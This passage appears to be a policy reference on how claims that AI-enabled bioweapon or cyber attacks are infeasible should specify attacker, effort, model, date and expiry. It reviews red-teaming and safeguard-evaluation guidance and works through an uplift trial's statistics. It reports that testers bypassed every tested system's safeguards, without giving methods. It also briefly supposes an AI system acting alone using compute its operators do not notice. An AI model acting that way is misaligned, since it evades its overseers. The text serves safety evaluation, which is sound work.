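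Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers ran into this problem early. By 2019 they had proposed many defences, and others had broken most of them soon after publication. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues wrote in response, tells testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who studies the particular defence and spends as long as it takes to beat it. Nobody can test that thoroughly, so the guide adds practical checks. If an attack succeeds more often with twice as many steps, the testers stopped too early. If a new attack also fails against a defence known to be broken, the attack is probably faulty.

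The guide also protects the defender from unfair criticism. An attack that beats the defence but falls outside the claim's stated limits doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. An author can therefore make a claim very hard to refute by describing a weak attacker. Requiring authors to describe the attacker doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers notice it.

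The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second public draft, January 2025) recommends that developers write threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile names the attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the tasks the model could help with. Developers then compare their red team, the people they ask to attack the model, with the real attacker in expertise, resources and time. If the red team is weaker, they can give it extra access or divide the task into easier pieces. They should allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the results, but the draft lets them decide how much. It also acknowledges that developers may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, and that a realistic simulation could be too dangerous or unethical.

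In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute says developers should state what their safeguards must prevent. It treats a description of the attacker as a useful extra, calling it "valuable" to add which threat actors the developers considered and what they assumed. The institute also recommends regular reassessment, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

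The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes precisely who might steal a model but is vague about who might misuse one. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must protect unreleased model weights against outside groups that start without access and are roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. This description almost exactly matches RAND's OC3 attacker category.

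The code has no such figures for misuse. A company must use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what the attackers in its own risk scenarios could get out of the model, but the company decides who those attackers are. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, while the thieves it describes have several months.

Some developers do report part of their effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the code's elicitation requirement. It notes that Anthropic adapted its computing budget in some tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave some results for five tries at a task.

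The code does more than the other documents to keep claims up to date. A company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update its report if one occurs. For its most capable models, it must normally send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. A report has to name the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI capabilities that would enable it. It should also give the scores that would show the model has or lacks a capability, and what would prove the conclusions wrong. The paper's sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. That is more specific than most published claims, but it leaves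 out how long the group would work and how many failed attempts it could make. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet all of them by accurately describing a poor test.

In other dangerous industries, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain the document until they retire the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case, one of which is the scope in which the argument holds.

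*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, adapts the method to the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. A developer describes how an attack might happen, chooses tasks that stand in for parts of it, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim. A critic can then examine each connection, for example whether a model that fails a stand-in task would also fail at the real attack.

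These documents give the least information about how many attempts an attacker gets and what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Companies' own descriptions can be even vaguer. Anthropic's phrase "well-resourced threat actors" doesn't specify how many people, how much money or how much time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks, point out that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. Regulators can't do that well if they don't know which attackers a company had in mind.

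### A proposed form

The form below is this reference's own proposal. It borrows most of its items from the documents above.

| Item | What the claim should state | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway and outcome | The steps it covers and the result that counts as success | U.S. AI Safety Institute: tasks and harm in a threat profile |
| Meaning of "infeasible" | Forbidden by physics or mathematics, searched for but not found, beyond a stated attacker, or unlikely to be tried | None specific |
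| Attacker | Skill and knowledge, people, money, time, access, and number of attempts | European Commission: figures for weight thieves, without attempts |
| Cost of failure | What the attacker loses, and whether they can try again | None specific |
| AI model and date | Exact version, tools, safeguards on or off, and date of the test | McCaslin and colleagues: version and safeguards |
| Effort spent | The claimant's people, hours, money and tries | U.S. AI Safety Institute: the red team's expertise, resources and time |
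| Extrapolation | How the claimant got from that effort to the attacker's | *Safety case template for frontier AI*: links between tests and claim |
| Overturning finding | A result that would make the claimant withdraw the claim | McCaslin and colleagues: falsification conditions |
| Expiry date | When readers should stop relying on it without a new check | European Commission: updates every six months |

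An infeasibility claim should state the pathway and outcome first, because blocking one route to harm leaves others open and an attacker with a smaller goal may not need the difficult steps. The meaning of "infeasible" determines what evidence is relevant. For example, a better method can refute a claim based on a failed search, cheaper computers can refute one based on a budget, and a single determined person can refute the claim that nobody will try.

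An infeasibility claim should list the attacker's resources separately because they don't always rise together, as the HAWK attack showed. The number of attempts should include attempts by other attackers who might try the same thing. The claim should also state what an attacker risks by failing, since someone who risks arrest each time can't count on twenty tries. It should give the model and date because results change quickly, as they did between Forescout's two tests.

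Authors most often leave out their own effort and how they extrapolated from it. Suppose that a tester completes four of an attack's ten steps after 100 hours and six after 200 hours. The tester could truthfully report that 200 hours weren't enough. But if every doubling of the time adds two steps, the attack takes

200 × 2² = 800 hours,

or 20 weeks for one person working full time. Later steps may be harder, in which case the estimate is too low. Either way, a reader who knows that progress was still continuing at 200 hours will interpret the failure very differently from one who thinks that the tester was stuck.

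An infeasibility claim should state what finding would overturn it, so that a critic and a claimant can agree in advance on what would settle their dispute. The finding should be observable in a safe test.

The expiry date can come from a rough calculation if the claim depends on cost. Suppose that an attack now costs C, the attacker has a budget B, and the cost falls by a factor f each year. The attack comes within reach after

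log(C/B) / log(f) years.

An attack that costs ten times the attacker's budget is out of reach for about 3.3 years if its cost halves each year, but for only one year if its cost falls tenfold a year. A sudden discovery could make the claim false sooner, so a cautious author would set an earlier expiry date. Any part of the argument that rests on a law of physics needs no expiry date.

For an AI system acting alone, the entry for people should give the number of copies and any human helpers. The entry for money should include whatever computing power the system can use without its operators noticing.

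### The Active Site result in this form

Loosely stated, the trial's headline result is that AI does not help novices make biological weapons. Some readers will take this to mean that novices can't make such weapons even with AI. That is a different claim, and it depends on how many people succeeded.

In the AI group, four of 77 people completed all three core tasks. The 95% upper bound on the true rate p is the value at which four or fewer successes would have only a 5% chance:

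Σ C(77, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁷⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0 to 4.

The solution is about 11.5%, so a properly stated claim would be that in mid-2025, fewer than about 12% of people like the volunteers could complete three laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus if they worked alone for 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, using the leading AI models with no filters.

| Item | What the trial provides | What remains blank |
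|---|---|---|
| Pathway and outcome | Three separate tasks with harmless materials | All other stages, and whether people could connect them |
| Meaning of "infeasible" | Beyond most attackers of one kind | Whether those who failed lacked time or had reached their limit |
| Attacker | One person with at most two weeks' laboratory experience, 156 hours, unlimited tries and a free laboratory | Teams, trained people, longer efforts, and the price of a secret laboratory |
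| Cost of failure | None | The effect of possible arrest, injury or loss of materials |
| AI model and date | Leading models of June to August 2025, filters off | Later models |
| Effort spent | 153 volunteers, a team of four for more than a year, and $1.9 million | What a skilled user could have got out of the same models |
| Extrapolation | An estimate of AI's effect on a typical task of this kind | Any step from such tasks to a complete weapon |

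It is more accurate to call even these tasks "unlikely for any one novice in 156 hours" than "infeasible", since some of the volunteers completed them. At the observed success rate of 5.2%, ten people working separately would have about a 41% chance of at least one success, and at a rate of 12% the chance would be 72%. The claim that AI doesn't help is weaker still, because the trial's results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

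Anyone who quotes the result also has to say what finding would overturn it and when it expires. If the true rate were 12%, a repeat with 77 people would produce 15 or more successes only about 4% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the claim. The repeat would have to use the 2025 models, though, because 15 successes with newer models would show that the claim no longer applied, not that it had been wrong about 2025. Researchers are much more likely to test newer models, so the claim will probably go out of date before anybody refutes it.

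Counting the EU's six-month interval from the end of the trial would give an expiry date of the end of February 2026. After that date, the trial would still be good evidence about 2025 models, but a company shouldn't cite it as the reason for leaving safeguards off a new model.

### A warning in the same form

"AI will eventually let novices make biological weapons" has the opposite message and the same omissions. It gives no date and doesn't specify how much time or help the novices have. Someone who believes it could instead predict that, by the end of 2027, at least 20% of people with the same limited experience will complete the same three tasks, in the same time and laboratory, with the best model then available and its filters off. (The 20% is only an example.)

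If that prediction were true, a trial with 77 such people would produce nine or fewer successes only about 4% of the time. Suppose a sceptic says the rate for the same models is at most 12%.

| Successes among 77 people | What follows |
|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | Strong evidence against the warning |
| 10 to 14 | Neither side has to give way |
| 15 or more | Strong evidence against the sceptic |

A larger trial would narrow the middle range, where results are ambiguous. The two sides could agree on the trial's size beforehand, which would be more useful than arguing afterwards over what an ambiguous result meant.

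The new version is much narrower than the original because it covers only laboratory tasks. It leaves out the rest of the work and whether anybody would attempt it. Someone who gave the original warning could fairly object that the test ignores what worries them most. But nobody can lawfully test the whole pathway, so the person giving the warning should present their claims about the remaining steps as their own judgement and give their reasons.

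An infeasibility claim should specify a minimum attack size as well as a date. The WMD Commission's forecast gave a date but no minimum size. A threshold such as 100 deaths would have excluded the ricin letters from the attacks that counted.

### Stating effort without a method

Claimants can report how hard they tried without publishing methods an attacker could use. They can give the number and qualifications of the testers, the hours and money spent, the number of independent attempts, and whether results were still improving with more effort. They can also say how often the same testers succeed with a model known to have the dangerous capability.

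The UK institute does something similar for safeguards. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, its trends report gives the time its testers took to bypass them but not the method. The institute found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, which is useful for the public to know even without the details.

A few items in the form could help an attacker if filled in too specifically. Knowing which step defeated a team of experts shows an attacker where to concentrate money and effort, so for biological weapons it is better to publish the total effort than the effort for each step. Likewise, the finding that would overturn the claim should be stated as a result, such as a team of a certain size completing a set of harmless tasks, and not as the technique that might achieve it.

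Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the complete code of a defence so that others can look for mistakes. The same openness would be reckless for a dangerous biological experiment. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Under the EU's code, companies send the AI Office a report that is complete except where national security law requires removals. Where a public version is necessary, they publish a summary without the sensitive parts.

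This is weaker than letting anybody repeat the work, because readers have to trust the people who saw the evidence. The statement should at least include who they were, what they examined and whether they disagreed. SecureBio's premise that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills would be a good candidate for such a review. A panel with security clearance could examine it and publish only the verdict and how confident the panel was.

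### Objections

The form could encourage false precision. RAND's experts disagreed considerably about the strongest attackers, and for an AI takeover most entries would be guesses. Authors should be free to give a range, use words or write "unknown". Even a crude range can be useful, as the early cost estimates for breaking DES were. People will no doubt still quote numbers without their conditions, such as the 12% without the 156 hours, and the form can at best make the full claim easy to find.

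The form would also take time to complete. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to ask for much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, and found that many of the sample answers they wrote needed only a few sentences. Most entries here should be just as short, since testers usually know how many hours they spent and which model they used. Extrapolation and the expiry date require more thought, but a company should consider both anyway before it leaves off a safeguard. A full form would be excessive for a casual remark in an interview, where naming the attacker and the date would be enough.

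A bigger worry is that people will fill in the form mechanically. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against following its checklist blindly. Some useless defences would probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 failed at least one. A completed form shows what someone claims, and readers still have to judge whether the claim is true.

The most serious objection is that attackers could use the form to learn what they need. This risk is fairly small for an infeasibility claim because the author has to describe only the strongest attacker the claim covers, as in smartcard ratings. A statement that ten professionals with $1 million would fail discourages weaker groups, but a state can't learn from it how much more it would have to spend. Attackers could still learn something from changes over time. If a company's claim covers a well-funded group one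 year and only a lone novice the next, attackers can infer that the attack has become easier.

Warnings carry more risk, because a specific warning has to describe an attacker with enough resources to succeed. Someone with those resources might learn from it that a plan they had dismissed could work. For biological weapons, authors should therefore state public warnings in terms of harmless stand-in tasks, as in the example above, and give any estimate for the real pathway only to officials who can act on it.
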